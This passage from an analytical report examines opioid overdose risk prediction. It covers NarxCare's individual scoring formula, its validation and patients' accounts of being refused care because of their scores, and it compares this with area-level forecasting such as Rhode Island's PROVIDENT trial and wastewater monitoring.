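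Two other FTC cases were larger. BetterHelp, an online counselling service, agreed in 2023 to pay $7.8 million over its sharing of data with companies such as Facebook and Snapchat. Cerebral, which offered treatment for mental health and substance use, agreed in 2024 to pay more than $7 million. The FTC alleged that Cerebral had sent the data of nearly 3.2 million people to outside companies, and the case also concerned misleading cancellation policies. These are documented disclosures of sensitive data, but they do not show that an advertiser used the data to calculate anyone's risk of addiction or to deny them a service.

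### The case against strict confidentiality

Secrecy can also harm patients. For example, a man who takes methadone from an addiction clinic might come to an emergency department with severe anxiety. PDMPs often do not show methadone from such clinics, because Part 2 requires the patient's consent before a clinic reports it. A doctor who does not know about the methadone may prescribe a benzodiazepine, and the two drugs together can stop the patient's breathing. Part 2 allows disclosure in a medical emergency, but a doctor has to suspect that a record exists before asking for it.

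Data Privacy and Security Insider notes that the old consent rules also made hospitals with a single records system either keep addiction records separate or repeatedly ask patients for permission. According to Stollings, the Association for Behavioral Health and Wellness argues that separating these records leaves clinicians with incomplete information about their patients. The association represents health insurers, which also benefit from easier access, but that does not weaken the medical argument.

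Evidence that pooled data reduce harm is mixed. *Big Data and the Opioid Crisis* quotes research by Buchmueller and Carey on states that required prescribers to check the PDMP. The share of Medicare patients with opioid prescriptions from five or more prescribers fell by 8%, and the share using five or more pharmacies fell by over 15%. These are changes in prescribing, and Beletsky objects that researchers have too often judged PDMPs by the supply of medicines instead of by risky drug use and overdoses. In Florida, deaths from oxycodone fell sharply after the state introduced its database, but pain clinic closures had peaked two months earlier, so the database may explain only part of the fall.

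Missing records also make models harder to build and test. Frimpong and Hlormenu point out that Part 2 affects the pooling and reuse of addiction data for building and testing models. Around 2013, for example, the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid began removing claims related to substance use disorders from the data it gave researchers, citing Part 2. Austin Frakt and Nicholas Bagley, writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015, estimated that this removed about 4.5% of inpatient Medicare claims and 8% of inpatient Medicaid claims. The agency later restored them. Some of a model's correct flags could have looked like false alarms in tests on the reduced data, as with undiagnosed cases.

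These are good reasons to let doctors see a patient's medicines and to let researchers test models on complete data in secure systems. They do not support access for police, employers or life insurers, who neither prevent dangerous prescriptions nor test models. The 2024 revision follows this distinction by making it easier to share records for care while restricting their use against patients. It also weakens the objection about dangerous combinations, because a patient can now share a treatment record with all their doctors by signing once.

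The remaining drawback of requiring consent is that some patients will not sign. Wei and colleagues' Arizona survey suggests that many would, at least for their own care. Abolishing the requirement could backfire if, as Beletsky argues, weak confidentiality drives people away from treatment.

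## What happens to a person who is marked as high risk?

In the US, a risk score is most likely to affect a patient when a doctor or pharmacist decides whether to supply an opioid. Many of them see a score from NarxCare, commercial software that analyses prescription records from state prescription drug monitoring programs (PDMPs). Some patients report that they lost pain treatment, a doctor or a medicine for addiction because of their score. No study described here measured NarxCare's effect on patients' health, so claims about its benefits and harms depend heavily on indirect evidence.

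### NarxCare's scores

Bamboo Health, formerly Appriss Health, makes NarxCare. More than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy chains use it, according to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Frequently Asked Questions*. Over 40 states and territories run their PDMPs on the company's software, but many of these may not use NarxCare. Confusing that software with NarxCare could explain higher published counts, such as the 44 of 54 programs that McElfresh and colleagues reported and the 52 of 54 in *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024*.

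A NarxCare report can show three "Narx Scores", for opioids, sedatives and stimulants, each from 000 to 999. The first two digits show how the patient compares with other people in the state's database. The last digit is the number of active prescriptions of that type.

Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024) explains the calculation. For opioids, the software counts the patient's prescribers and pharmacies, the total dose, and the days on which prescriptions from different prescribers overlap. It does this for the past two months, six months, year and two years, converts each count to a rank between 0 and 99, and averages the four periods. In the manual's example, a patient who used six prescribers and four pharmacies in 60 days has average ranks of 77 for prescribers, 61 for pharmacies, 84 for opioid dose, 0 for sedative dose and 57 for overlaps. Opioid dose has a weight of three,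 overlaps have a weight of two, and the others have a weight of one:

(77 + 61 + 3 × 84 + 0 + 2 × 57) / 8 = 63.

The patient has two active opioid prescriptions, so the score is 632. About 78% of patients score 200 or less, and about 1% score 600 or more. Someone who takes a high dose from one doctor and one pharmacy should score between 200 and 500.

Appriss Health's *Explain these scores* (2019), a guide on Michigan's PDMP website, advised clinicians to discuss the risks and benefits with a patient whose score was 000, since this might be a first prescription. It gave the same basic advice for scores of 010 to 200 and of 201 to 650, which was to review the prescriptions for unsafe conditions and discuss any concerns with the patient.

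NarxCare also calculates an Overdose Risk Score, again from 000 to 999. Bamboo Health fitted the score's logistic regression model to data on more than 5,000 people in a Midwestern state who died of an overdose between 2013 and 2016 and 500,000 patients who did not. The current version has ten inputs.

| Input | Weight |
|---|---|
| Past use of medication for OUD | 30.4% |
| High-risk opioid prescriptions in the past year, such as fentanyl patches or very high daily doses | 18.9% |
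| Male sex | 15.8% |
| Number of pharmacies that dispensed opioids or sedatives in the past year | 10.1% |
| Age (highest for middle-aged people) | up to 6.3% |
| Overlapping opioid or sedative prescriptions in the past year | 6.1% |
| More than six opioid prescriptions in the past year | 4.9% |
| Three other measures | under 1% each |

One of the manual's examples is a 56-year-old man whose only listed prescription is for testosterone. His score is 320, mainly because of his age and sex. The company had earlier assured patients in *About NarxCare* (Appriss Health) that the scores treated everyone's data the same regardless of age or sex, but that is no longer true of the Overdose Risk Score. The source of the weight for sex is also unclear, because Bamboo Health says it matched the two training groups by age and sex, and exact matching would have hidden any difference in risk between men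 and women.

### Does the Overdose Risk Score predict overdose?

Bamboo Health says the score shows how closely a patient's prescriptions, age and sex resemble those of people who died of an overdose. The company says the score "does not predict" whether the patient will die of one, now or in the future.

The company and its state clients have described the score differently elsewhere. In *Overdose Risk Score*, a tutorial on the Texas PDMP's website, it represents "the risk of unintentional overdose death", which doubles about every 100 points. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) calls it an indicator of the likelihood of such a death. The *NarxCare Product Sheet* (2019) advertised "predictive risk scores" for overdose and addiction.

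The distinction between resemblance and prediction is weak, because all risk models work from resemblance and none can determine whether a particular person will have the event. A pharmacist who sees a high number under the heading "Overdose Risk Score" will naturally read it as a forecast. McElfresh and colleagues found a similar contradiction in the instructions. The marketing material described the score as only for raising awareness, while user guides recommended actions for particular score ranges.

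The company's own test suggests that the score predicts overdose deaths only weakly. It applied the current version to people in another state between 2017 and 2023, and published these rounded counts:

| Overdose Risk Score | Died of an overdose | Did not | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000–199 | 20 | 5,500 | 0.4% |
| 200–299 | 80 | 5,700 | 1.4% |
| 300–399 | 180 | 13,100 | 1.4% |
| 400–499 | 90 | 5,200 | 1.7% |
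| 500–999 | 30 | 1,700 | 1.7% |

Scores below 200 identified a safer group, but above 200 a higher score made little difference. In the training data, people with scores of 500 to 599 had 182 times the odds of death of the lowest-scoring group. In the new state, people with scores of 500 or above had 4.8 times the odds.

Bamboo Health reports a "precision", or PPV, of 73% for this test, although every threshold in the table gives a PPV below 2%. The 73% fits the reported sensitivity (75%) and specificity (73%) only if about half of the people tested had died, so the company probably calculated it on such a sample. A doctor who took it to mean that 73 of every 100 high-scoring patients would overdose would greatly overestimate their risk.

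The same problem may explain why *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (Wang, Stofer and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower PPVs than the company did. Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild the older version of the model from its published description, using Californian prescription records and a national insurance database. Their PPVs ranged from 1% to 32%, compared with the company's 75%. They suggest that the company may have used undisclosed inputs or processing, or let information about the outcome leak into the training data. But the 75% also fits a sample in which half the people had died, which could account for much of the gap. The results are only loosely comparable in any case, because Wang and colleagues had no overdose deaths to predict and used diagnoses or the start of addiction medication instead.

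### What patients report

The best-documented account comes from Kathryn, a 32-year-old graduate student in Michigan who took opioids for endometriosis, a painful condition of the tissue around the womb. In WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021), she describes going to hospital in July 2020 and receiving opioids through a drip. On the fourth day, a staff member told her that she had high scores in her chart and would get no more. The hospital discharged her while she was still in pain. About two weeks later, her gynaecologist's practice wrote to say it would no longer treat her, citing "a report from the NarxCare database".

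Kathryn came to suspect that her dogs' prescriptions had raised her score. Vets had prescribed them opioids, sedatives and barbiturates, and pharmacies record such prescriptions under the owner's name. The company told WIRED that pets' prescriptions very rarely raise a patient's scores. Kathryn was also taking a benzodiazepine for post-traumatic stress disorder, which is dangerous to combine with opioids. The letter is good evidence that the practice acted on a NarxCare report, but the report includes the full list of prescriptions, and her doctor might have made the same decision from the list alone.

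In August 2022, Elizabeth Amirault was in Indiana waiting for a scan before a hip replacement. She recalls in KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* that a nurse practitioner told her that her Narx Score was too high for him to give her any opioids. Her account attributes the refusal directly to the score, but it relies on her memory of the conversation.

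Ryan Ward, a recovery advocate in Florida, had taken buprenorphine for years when his pharmacy stopped stocking it in 2018. A Walmart, two branches of CVS and three of Walgreens turned him away. A pharmacist at a seventh shop looked him up, found a very high Overdose Risk Score, and filled the prescription because she saw no sense in withholding a medicine that prevents overdoses. This doesn't show that the score caused the six refusals, since some pharmacies may have been reluctant to supply buprenorphine to any new customer.

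WIRED also reports that in 2017 a hospital doctor asked Bev Schechtman why she took a benzodiazepine, learned that she had been sexually abused as a child, and for that reason refused her intravenous opioids for kidney stones. NarxCare probably had nothing to do with the refusal. A widely used questionnaire, the Opioid Risk Tool, counted sexual abuse as a risk factor for women but not for men. Its designer, Lynn Webster, says he never meant doctors to use it to deny pain treatment. A later version removes this difference between the sexes.

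These accounts support the concern that clinicians use scores as a reason to refuse care, despite the company's instructions. They cannot show how often this happens, because patients who had no trouble have little reason to contact a journalist or join an online group about NarxCare. Neither article includes the clinicians' side of these encounters.

Clinicians also have their own reasons to be cautious, because officials can use PDMP data to investigate unusual prescribing. KFF Health News describes Lesly Pompy, a Michigan pain specialist who lost his licence and faced criminal charges over his prescribing before a jury acquitted him on all counts. A doctor who prescribes to someone with a high score may have to defend that decision if the patient overdoses, but is unlikely to be investigated for leaving a patient in pain.

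### How ordinary care can resemble misuse

Suppose a woman has a hip operation, and within two months her surgeon, a hospital doctor, her family doctor and a pain specialist each prescribe an opioid. The prescriptions overlap on six days, and she uses three pharmacies because of stock shortages. Under the example conversion tables in Bamboo Health's manual, the first two digits of her opioid score would be about 26. If her surgeon alone had prescribed the same total dose and she had collected it from one pharmacy, those digits would be 16. Shortages and divided care would therefore move her into the highest-scoring 22% of patients.

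The company acknowledges this kind of problem in its manual, which gives the example of a man with back pain who has seen 17 prescribers in a year and has an opioid score of 671. The company points out that he may attend a clinic where the staff change, or depend on emergency departments because he cannot get regular care, but the software counts 17 prescribers in either case.

*Paths Forward for Clinicians Amidst the Rise of Unregulated Clinical Decision Support* (Buonora, Axson and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which 20% of the people who met a common definition of "doctor and pharmacy shopping" had cancer. Anyone with several serious conditions may need several specialists. Stefan Kertesz, a professor of medicine at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told WIRED that the scores therefore encourage doctors to abandon the sickest patients.

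A long journey to a pharmacy can also look suspicious, but the software probably does not take it into account. The company told WIRED that it does not use distance, although a 2018 post on its website had suggested that it might. A pharmacist can still see from the addresses in the report that a patient lives far away. A rural patient who collects one prescription near a distant specialist and the next at home also adds a second pharmacy to the count.

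### The 2023 critique and the company's reply

Buonora and colleagues, who work in pain medicine, addiction medicine and bioethics, argued in 2023 that there was too little evidence to justify NarxCare's wide use. They objected that nobody outside Bamboo Health could test the model, that its errors could most harm people with complicated illnesses, and that the company had not shown any effect on overdoses or hospital admissions. They wanted hospitals to remove unregulated tools like this from their records systems or add a warning to them. The same year, a policy group asked the US Food and Drug Administration to take NarxCare off the market, but the agency rejected the petition on procedural grounds, according to Anson.

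The study that Bamboo Health cites most prominently compared Narx Scores with a questionnaire about substance use. The researchers, who had no ties to the company, recruited 1,523 people collecting opioid prescriptions from 19 pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana. Buonora and colleagues report that the scores had a false positive rate of 17% and a false negative rate of 13%, and that their agreement with the questionnaire beyond chance was 0.35, where 1 is perfect. Wrongly high scores were most common among people with worse pain and among those who were widowed, retired, disabled or on leave from work.

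The lead researcher considered the score useful for initial screening, which is defensible if a high score leads only to further questions. Bamboo Health's president went further in the company's announcement, saying the study confirmed NarxCare's ability "to assess a patient's risk of unintentional overdose death". But the study measured self-reported substance use and did not count overdoses.

In the three published tests that McElfresh and colleagues reviewed, the Overdose Risk Score was somewhat predictive of opioid-related outcomes, about as much as simple warning signs were. Other researchers have linked Narx Scores to outcomes that have little to do with overdose. In *Admission NarxCare Narcotic Scores Are Associated With Increased Odds of Readmission*, a study of 1,136 knee replacements, 21% of patients with opioid scores of 500 or more had a complication within 30 days, compared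 with 6% of those with a score of 0. High scores may partly reflect poor health. If so, they could help a surgeon plan aftercare but mislead a pharmacist who reads them as a sign of misuse.

Bamboo Health generally responds to critics by saying that NarxCare supports clinicians' judgement and should never be the only reason to give or withhold a medicine. It denies that the software stigmatises patients and says that the scores do not use race, ethnicity, insurance status or payment method. Error rates could still differ between groups, because groups differ in illness, disability and access to a regular doctor, all of which affect the prescription counts.

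Bamboo Health also rejects the description of NarxCare as a "black box". It has a point, since it has now published the inputs and their approximate weights. Earlier critics worried about inputs such as criminal records and diagnoses, which the company's own marketing had mentioned, but the company says NarxCare has never included them. Outside researchers still lack the full formula and the overdose death data they would need to test NarxCare properly.

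### From a high score to an overdose

There is little evidence about how NarxCare affects prescribing, and this report has none about how it affects health. According to WIRED, a company data scientist said in a webinar that opioid prescribing had fallen about 10% faster in six states after they adopted NarxCare. That decline may include both dangerous prescriptions that doctors were right to stop and treatment that patients needed. When asked about patients' lives, she said the company was looking for data on outcomes.

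Research on PDMPs in general gives some reason for concern. The economist Angela Kilby compared insurance claims from 38 states that introduced monitoring programs at different times between 2004 and 2014. She found higher medical spending, more pain among hospital patients and more missed workdays after programs began, although she had expected less prescribing to make people healthier and more productive. Her data end before NarxCare became widespread, so the study does not measure the effect of adding a score.

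Suddenly refusing opioids to patients who have taken them for a long time is dangerous. Their bodies have adapted to the drug, so stopping abruptly causes withdrawal symptoms such as sweating, vomiting, anxiety and severe pain. Rapid dose changes can also increase the risk of depression and suicide, according to KFF Health News. Tolerance falls after a period without opioids, so a dose that was once safe can stop a person's breathing. Street opioids are even more dangerous because the buyer does not know their strength.

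WIRED cites a nearly threefold risk of overdose death among long-term opioid patients whose prescriptions ended without effective alternative care. Buonora and colleagues cite studies that associate forced dose reductions and dismissal by a doctor with more overdoses. These are associations, and they may partly reflect that doctors are more likely to stop opioids when a patient is already in trouble. Even so, it would be reckless to assume that stopping is the safe choice. *Nonconsensual Dose Reduction Mandates are Not Justified Clinically or Ethically* (2020) argues that neither the clinical evidence nor the CDC's 2016 prescribing guideline supports forcing reductions on long-term patients. This objection does not apply to gradual reductions that the patient has agreed to.

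The full path from a high score to an overdose has several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Clinicians refuse care because of a score | Patients' accounts and one letter, but no count of how often |
| NarxCare reduces opioid prescribing | A company figure for six states |
| Stopping long-term opioids leads to overdose | Measured association, with the cause uncertain |
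| Patients who lose a prescription buy street drugs | Reports from patients and advocates |
| NarxCare causes overdoses | Inferred from the other steps |

Schechtman, who is now vice president of a pain patients' group, told KFF Health News that some people who lose their medicines turn to illicit sources. Nationally, the amount of opioids prescribed fell by 60% between 2011 and 2020, while the overdose death rate at least doubled. These figures are consistent with Schechtman's account but don't prove it, because fentanyl spread through the drug supply in the same period and killed many people who had never had a prescription.

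### Labelling theory

Sociologists including Edwin Lemert and Howard Becker developed labelling theory in the 1950s and 1960s to explain how a society's response to rule-breaking can produce more of it. Many people break a rule without thinking of themselves as deviant. If others find out and treat one of them as an "addict" or a "criminal", that person may lose jobs and friends, spend more time with people who have the same label, and come to accept the label. Lemert called the behaviour that follows from the label "secondary deviance". Later researchers on mental illness described a milder version, in which people who know how others see the label expect rejection, hide their condition and avoid treatment.

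Critics of the theory reply that the behaviour often comes first and that a label can be accurate. A person who injects heroin every day did not become addicted because a model gave him a high score. The theory better explains why his life may get harder after he is labelled, and why he may not ask for help.

NarxCare could create this kind of loop even if the patient's attitude never changes. A patient whose usual pharmacy refuses a prescription has to try others, and one whose doctor ends their relationship needs a new prescriber. The additional pharmacies and prescribers raise the patient's score. In the manual's example tables, going from one pharmacy to three in two months raises the average pharmacy rank from 16 to 42. The next pharmacist sees a higher score and may not know that an earlier refusal contributed to it. This effect follows from the formula, but no study described here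 has measured how often it happens.

### When a score outweighs a patient's word

The philosopher Pozzi (2023) argues in *Automated opioid risk scores* that the scores can wrong patients as people who have knowledge. She draws on Miranda Fricker's idea of hermeneutical injustice, which occurs when people cannot understand an experience, or explain it to others, because no shared concept fits it. For example, before doctors recognised postpartum depression, a woman who had it might feel ashamed of failing as a mother, and neither she nor her doctor could name what was wrong.

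Pozzi argues that risk-scoring software replaces the medical meaning of addiction with its own, a pattern in the records. The software also has more authority than it deserves, because doctors must take it into account but cannot correct it. As a result, doctor and patient may both fail to understand why a score is high, which makes it hard to discuss. This most harms patients whom doctors already tend to disbelieve, such as those with chronic pain or a history of addiction.

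She supports this with interviews in which doctors described using PDMP reports. One kept the report secret from patients as far as possible, which left them no chance to explain it. Another would leave the room to check it, then accuse the patient of dishonesty and refuse to prescribe. The patient could respond, but the doctor had already decided that they were lying.

Even a fair-minded doctor may give little weight to a high-risk patient's denial that she misuses opioids. People who misuse opioids and people who don't will both deny it, so the doctor may disregard her answer and rely on the score. Specific explanations are harder to ignore. If the doctor shows her the list of prescriptions, she can say that one was for her dog and another was from the surgeon who operated on her hip, and the doctor can check. She can't offer such explanations if all she is shown is a score of 632.

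Some of Pozzi's factual premises are weak. She lists criminal history, sexual abuse and distance travelled among the score's inputs, but the company says it uses none of them. The interviews were about prescription reports, so they do not show that adding a score makes doctors less willing to listen. Prescription records can also protect patients from dangerous drug combinations. Her argument is much more convincing when a clinician treats the score as conclusive than when the clinician uses it as a reason to check the patient's prescription records and ask about them.

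### When a correct label harms and when it helps

Better accuracy would not remove all of these harms. Ward had been treated for addiction for years, so a mark for addiction treatment was correct. The current formula gives that history more weight than any other input. The link with overdose may well be real, since people with OUD are at higher risk than most patients. But buprenorphine lowers that risk, and WIRED reports that it cuts the death rate from OUD by half or more. A pharmacist who refuses to supply it because of the score puts the patient in greater danger.

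In a related flaw, the older version of the model counted buprenorphine towards the total opioid dose, so treatment could raise a patient's score. Bamboo Health acknowledged this in 2023 and advised clinicians to check the prescriptions behind the score. The current version no longer counts the dose this way, but it shows past treatment as a "yes" or "no" beside the score. Any pharmacist who opens the report can see that the patient has been treated for addiction, and patients who know this may hesitate to start treatment.

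A correct label can help if it leads to an offer of care. Ohio's PDMP can show prescribers that a patient has had a non-fatal overdose. The Ohio Board of Pharmacy says in *OARRS Non-Fatal Drug Overdose Indicator* that the indicator is meant to coordinate care and improve access to medication for OUD, and that prescribers should not use it to end their relationship with a patient. Police cannot see it. The indicator records something that happened, so a doctor does not have to guess what it means, and the patient needs help whatever their prescription history looks like.

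NarxCare could serve the same purpose, since it can list the 30 nearest providers of buprenorphine treatment for a doctor to print. NarxCare's maker told WIRED that buprenorphine prescriptions had increased in areas that use it, but they may have increased elsewhere too. The trials of hospital addiction teams showed that many more people start medication when a specialist offers it in person. A list of addresses is much weaker help, and it is useless if the local pharmacy refuses to fill the prescription.

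### How long a score lasts and whether a patient can contest it

Narx Scores fall as prescriptions age. If the woman with the hip operation received no more opioids, the first two digits of her score would fall from about 26 to about 6 once the prescriptions were more than a year old, and to zero after two years. The Overdose Risk Score can last longer. The Texas tutorial warned that an earlier version could stay high even if a patient had used nothing for a year. Most inputs to the current version cover only the past year, but being male always adds to the score. Clinicians can download the report, and a copy saved in a medical file would still show the old score after the current one falls.

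A low score can be misleading too. If the software lacks the data to calculate a score, it displays "OOO" (three letter Os), which is easy to mistake for the lowest score, 000.

Patients cannot open NarxCare themselves, but they can ask the state for a copy of their PDMP records, on terms that vary by state, and ask it to correct mistakes. For patients who think the score itself is wrong, Appriss Health explained in its leaflet that the formula is the same for everyone and referred them back to the state if the data were wrong. Jennifer Oliva, a law professor who has studied NarxCare, told WIRED that some states do not allow corrections. Ward said that the company ignored him when he contacted it directly.

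If a clinic has saved the score in its records, a patient may be able to get it under HIPAA. For most people, however, it is more practical to ask the doctor or pharmacist which prescriptions caused concern, then explain them or have errors corrected. Bamboo Health also suggests complaining to the state's PDMP administrator or medical board about a wrongful refusal, but neither is likely to act in time for someone who will be in withdrawal the next day.

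Correcting errors would not necessarily help Kathryn, because her dogs' prescriptions may be recorded accurately. Some states require a paw print or similar symbol next to veterinary prescriptions, which makes them easier to explain, but WIRED found that these prescriptions can apparently still count towards the owner's score.

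## Is it better to predict for places than for individuals?

Many of these harms can occur only because a score belongs to a named person. Some researchers therefore prefer to predict which neighbourhoods will have the most overdoses and send help there, such as naloxone, outreach workers or drug checking (testing a sample of someone's street drugs and telling them what it contains). Area forecasts are better than individual scores for this purpose because they don't require anyone to be marked as high risk and can direct help to people who never see a doctor. However, they are of little use to a clinician deciding how to treat a patient.

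### How an area model works

PROVIDENT, a project in the US state of Rhode Island, is the main example of predicting for places. Researchers from Brown University, New York University and elsewhere built its model with the state health department. They divided the state into 809 census block groups, areas of roughly 600 to 3,000 residents. For each area, they collected data on past overdose deaths, ambulance calls for non-fatal opioid overdoses, and prescriptions for opioid painkillers and buprenorphine. They added figures on poverty, housing, land use and nearby services.

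The model uses data from the previous six to twelve months to predict overdose deaths in each area over the next six months. It relies mostly on boosted decision trees, the method behind many individual risk scores. The software then ranks the areas and selects the top 20%, including at least one in every city or town. The health department chose 20% because local organisations could realistically prioritise about that many areas. Before anyone used the model, the department also required the selected areas to contain at least 40% of later deaths.

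| How the 20% of areas are chosen | Share of deaths, July 2019 to June 2020 | Share of deaths, July 2020 to June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| At random (expected) | 20% | 20% |
| Most past deaths | 33.5% | 36.2% |
| PROVIDENT model | 40.2% | 44.1% |

The second period is the fairer test because the researchers had finished building the model before they checked it against those deaths. The areas the model prioritised accounted for a share of deaths about eight percentage points higher than those chosen by a simple ranking of past deaths. Rhode Island had roughly 370 overdose deaths a year at the time, so the model's priority areas would have included about 15 more of those deaths every six months. A simple rule that also counted ambulance calls might have narrowed the gap, but the researchers did not report one.

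Area models produce false alarms too. On the same rough figures, about 82 people died in the 162 selected areas in six months, so at least about half of those areas had no deaths. *Area-specific autoencoder spatiotemporal graph neural networks for opioid overdose death prediction* points out that small-area models often predict poorly because numbers in small populations vary so much. Larger areas give steadier forecasts but are less help to someone deciding where to park an outreach van.

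The selected areas also changed over time. *Trajectories of neighborhood-level overdose risk predictions for prioritization of harm reduction services* (Skinner, Goedel and colleagues, 2025) followed six sets of predictions between 2021 and 2024. The model selected 7.9% of areas every time and 73.4% rarely or never, while the remaining 18.7% moved in and out of the high-risk group. Outreach workers probably already know the areas that were selected every time, so a forecast is most useful for those that moved in and out. Some of that movement may be chance, however, because an area near the cutoff can cross it after one or two overdoses.

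### The PROVIDENT trial

The researchers tested the forecasts in a randomised trial from November 2021 to August 2024, assigning each of the state's 39 cities and towns to one of two groups. In the intervention group, which contained 499 of the 809 areas, local organisations could see on an online map which areas the model had selected. The map hid the predictions for the other 310 areas. Both groups continued to receive the usual overdose reports and services. Brown University's *Preventing Overdose Using Information and Data From the Environment (PROVIDENT)* lists these services as education for prescribers, naloxone, street outreach by people in recovery, and wider access to medication for opioid use disorder (OUD). The main outcome was the number of fatal and non-fatal overdoses per 10,000 residents.

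Syfrah (2021), a website that reproduces trial registry records, gives 9 April 2026 as the date the trial's results became public. Brandon Marshall, who led the trial, was due to discuss the findings two weeks later in an NDARC webinar, *Neighbourhood-level forecasting to predict and prevent overdose deaths* (2026). None of the project papers described here reports the effect on overdoses, but they do show how much people used the forecasts, which matters for interpreting any result.

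The map had 36 users, from three organisations that provided most of the state's harm reduction services, which try to make drug use less dangerous without requiring people to stop. *Assessing User Engagement With an Interactive Mapping Dashboard for Overdose Prevention*, by Skinner, Neill and colleagues, reports how many areas these users clicked on. In the first period, they clicked on 91.6% of the areas that the map showed as high risk, compared with 52.2% of the areas that the model had also selected but the map did not show. By the fifth period, the figures were 31.5% and 32.9%, so showing the forecasts no longer seemed to affect which areas users clicked on. A click also does not mean that an outreach worker visited the area, and users submitted planning or assessment forms for only 84 areas.

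The organisations had little staff time to spare. In *Sometimes I'm interested in seeing a fuller story to tell with numbers* (Gray, Krieger and colleagues, 2025), staff described covering several jobs at once and being repeatedly exposed to trauma. A fourth organisation had left the project because it needed its staff elsewhere. If the trial found no benefit, the reason might be that the forecasts were useless or that the organisations were unable to act on them.

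A positive result would also have to be interpreted carefully, because the three organisations together covered every city and town. Extra hours in an intervention town could mean fewer hours in a comparison town. Intervention towns might then have fewer overdoses than comparison towns partly because overdoses had risen in the comparison towns. Comparing the state's total with what it would have been without the forecasts would avoid this problem, but a trial within one state cannot make that comparison directly.

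As with individual scores, the outcome of predicting for places depends on the care that follows. The HEALing Communities Study used local data to help US communities expand naloxone distribution and access to medication. According to NIDA's *NIH-funded intervention did not impact opioid-related overdose death rates over evaluation period*, the intervention did not significantly reduce opioid overdose deaths. The researchers thought the pandemic and the spread of fentanyl might have weakened its effect.

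### The argument for a population approach

Allen and Cerdá (2022), who both also worked on PROVIDENT, argue in *Opportunities for opioid overdose prediction* that health authorities can prevent more overdoses with limited resources if they predict which places are at high risk and act before deaths occur. They do not reject individual prediction, and they praise a model by Lo-Ciganic's group, the subject of their commentary, for predicting overdoses among Medicaid patients well in two states. But they want more attention to population-wide prevention, and they warn that clinical algorithms must not cause further harm at a time when US authorities increasingly treat overdose as a crime.

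The Medicaid model covers only people with a history of opioid prescriptions. An outreach van in the right neighbourhood can help someone who has never had a prescription, has no insurance and would not tell a doctor about their drug use. Reaching such people is the clearest advantage of predicting for places, because street fentanyl now causes so many of the deaths.

Another argument for predicting for places is that mistakes may do less harm. Nicole Fitzgerald, the Columbia epidemiologist who criticised Epic's old training data, told Filter that a wrong area alert may lead a public health team to hand out naloxone that a community did not need, which she still considers a net benefit. A patient with a wrong individual score may face stigma or lose pain treatment.

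Fitzgerald is right about the kits, which are cheap and harmless, but outreach workers' time is scarce. A worker who spends the afternoon in a wrongly selected district cannot help people elsewhere, and nobody will know which overdose that worker might have prevented. In *Transforming data for harm reduction progress*, Marshall, Yedinak and colleagues (2023) list ethical concerns about using predictions to move urgently needed resources as one of PROVIDENT's main challenges. A false alarm about an area therefore does harm people, though the harm is spread more thinly than when a pharmacist turns away one patient. The harm is smallest when planners use the forecast to direct additional supplies and leave existing services where they are.

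Extra naloxone also has limits. *Comparing Projected Fatal Overdose Outcomes and Costs of Strategies* simulated overdoses in Rhode Island over three years and projected 756 deaths at the 2019 level of naloxone distribution. Someone who could have given naloxone was present at only 349 of them. Distributing 10,000 more kits, mainly to people who inject drugs, would prevent about 46 or 73 deaths, a worthwhile 6% or 10% of the total, depending on how programmes distributed them.

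National data also suggest caution about relying on naloxone alone. According to Brown University's *Fewer overdoses, not increased naloxone use, may help explain decline* (2026), naloxone use did not rise relative to the number of overdoses as US overdose deaths fell from 2023. This is consistent with naloxone saving people who receive it, but something else probably caused much of the decline.

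A population approach does not have to target particular places. Connections' *Challenges and risks associated with the use of linked data*, a summary of a 2021 review, suggests making treatment with medicines such as methadone easier to start and continue for everyone with OUD. This would avoid the risks of individual prediction, and districts would not have to compete for priority. But it requires enough clinics and staff.

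### Wastewater monitoring

People excrete traces of the drugs they take, so a laboratory can estimate how much of a drug a community uses by testing sewage from a treatment works. Filter describes this as a passive and anonymous sign of local drug use that can help organisations decide where to provide safer-use supplies. Sewage testing includes people who avoid doctors and would not answer a survey, and it could reveal a new drug before deaths appear in official records. Drug checking complements it by showing what a batch contains. Filter reports that machine learning may speed up the chemical analysis.

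Wastewater testing measures drug use, not overdoses. A rise in fentanyl could mean that more people are using it or that the same people are using more. It could also come partly from hospitals, which use fentanyl as an anaesthetic. The amount of a drug in the water does not show whether people are using it alone, when an overdose is much more likely to be fatal. A health department would still need ambulance call records and local knowledge to decide what to do.

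Anonymity also depends on where the sample comes from. A sample from a city's sewage works reveals almost nothing about any one resident, but one from the drain of a prison, hostel or student residence shows drug use in a small group that the authorities can identify and punish. Cities can largely avoid this risk by sampling only at points that serve many thousands of people.

### What can go wrong with area predictions

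A map of future overdoses could lead police to patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily. Because of this risk, the PROVIDENT researchers had everyone with access to their map sign an agreement not to share its information with law enforcement, according to Gray and colleagues. The agreement binds outreach staff but would not necessarily stop another agency from building its own map with similar data.

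Heavier policing would affect some neighbourhoods more than others. In the later test period, the model selected 52.5% of urban areas where most residents were not white, but only 5.0% of those where most were white. Ranking by past deaths would have selected 42.7% and 13.4%. Compared with that simple rule, using the model would direct more help to non-white neighbourhoods if the selected areas received naloxone and treatment, but would make the harm more unequal if they received patrols, because people who fear arrest may hesitate to call an ambulance.

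Even if police are not involved, a label can damage a neighbourhood's reputation. A landlord or employer who sees the neighbourhood on a public list might treat all its residents as likely drug users. Keeping the list behind a password reduces this risk but also makes it harder for residents to question why their area was chosen or passed over. A health department could publish the method and consult residents without publishing the list.

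Maps of small areas can also expose individuals. If a map shows one overdose in a district of 600 people, a neighbour who saw the ambulance may know whose it was. PROVIDENT's map reduced this risk by showing whether an area was high risk instead of individual overdoses. Predicting for places reduces the consent problem but does not remove it, because PROVIDENT's model still used personal health information collected for public health monitoring. An ethics board approved this use without each person's authorisation because it judged the privacy risk to be minimal.

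The most serious practical limit is that, even in the better test period, 56% of overdose deaths occurred outside the selected areas. A service that moved all its outreach into those areas would miss more than half of the people who later died. The forecast can justify extra visits to some places, but the rest still need a basic service.

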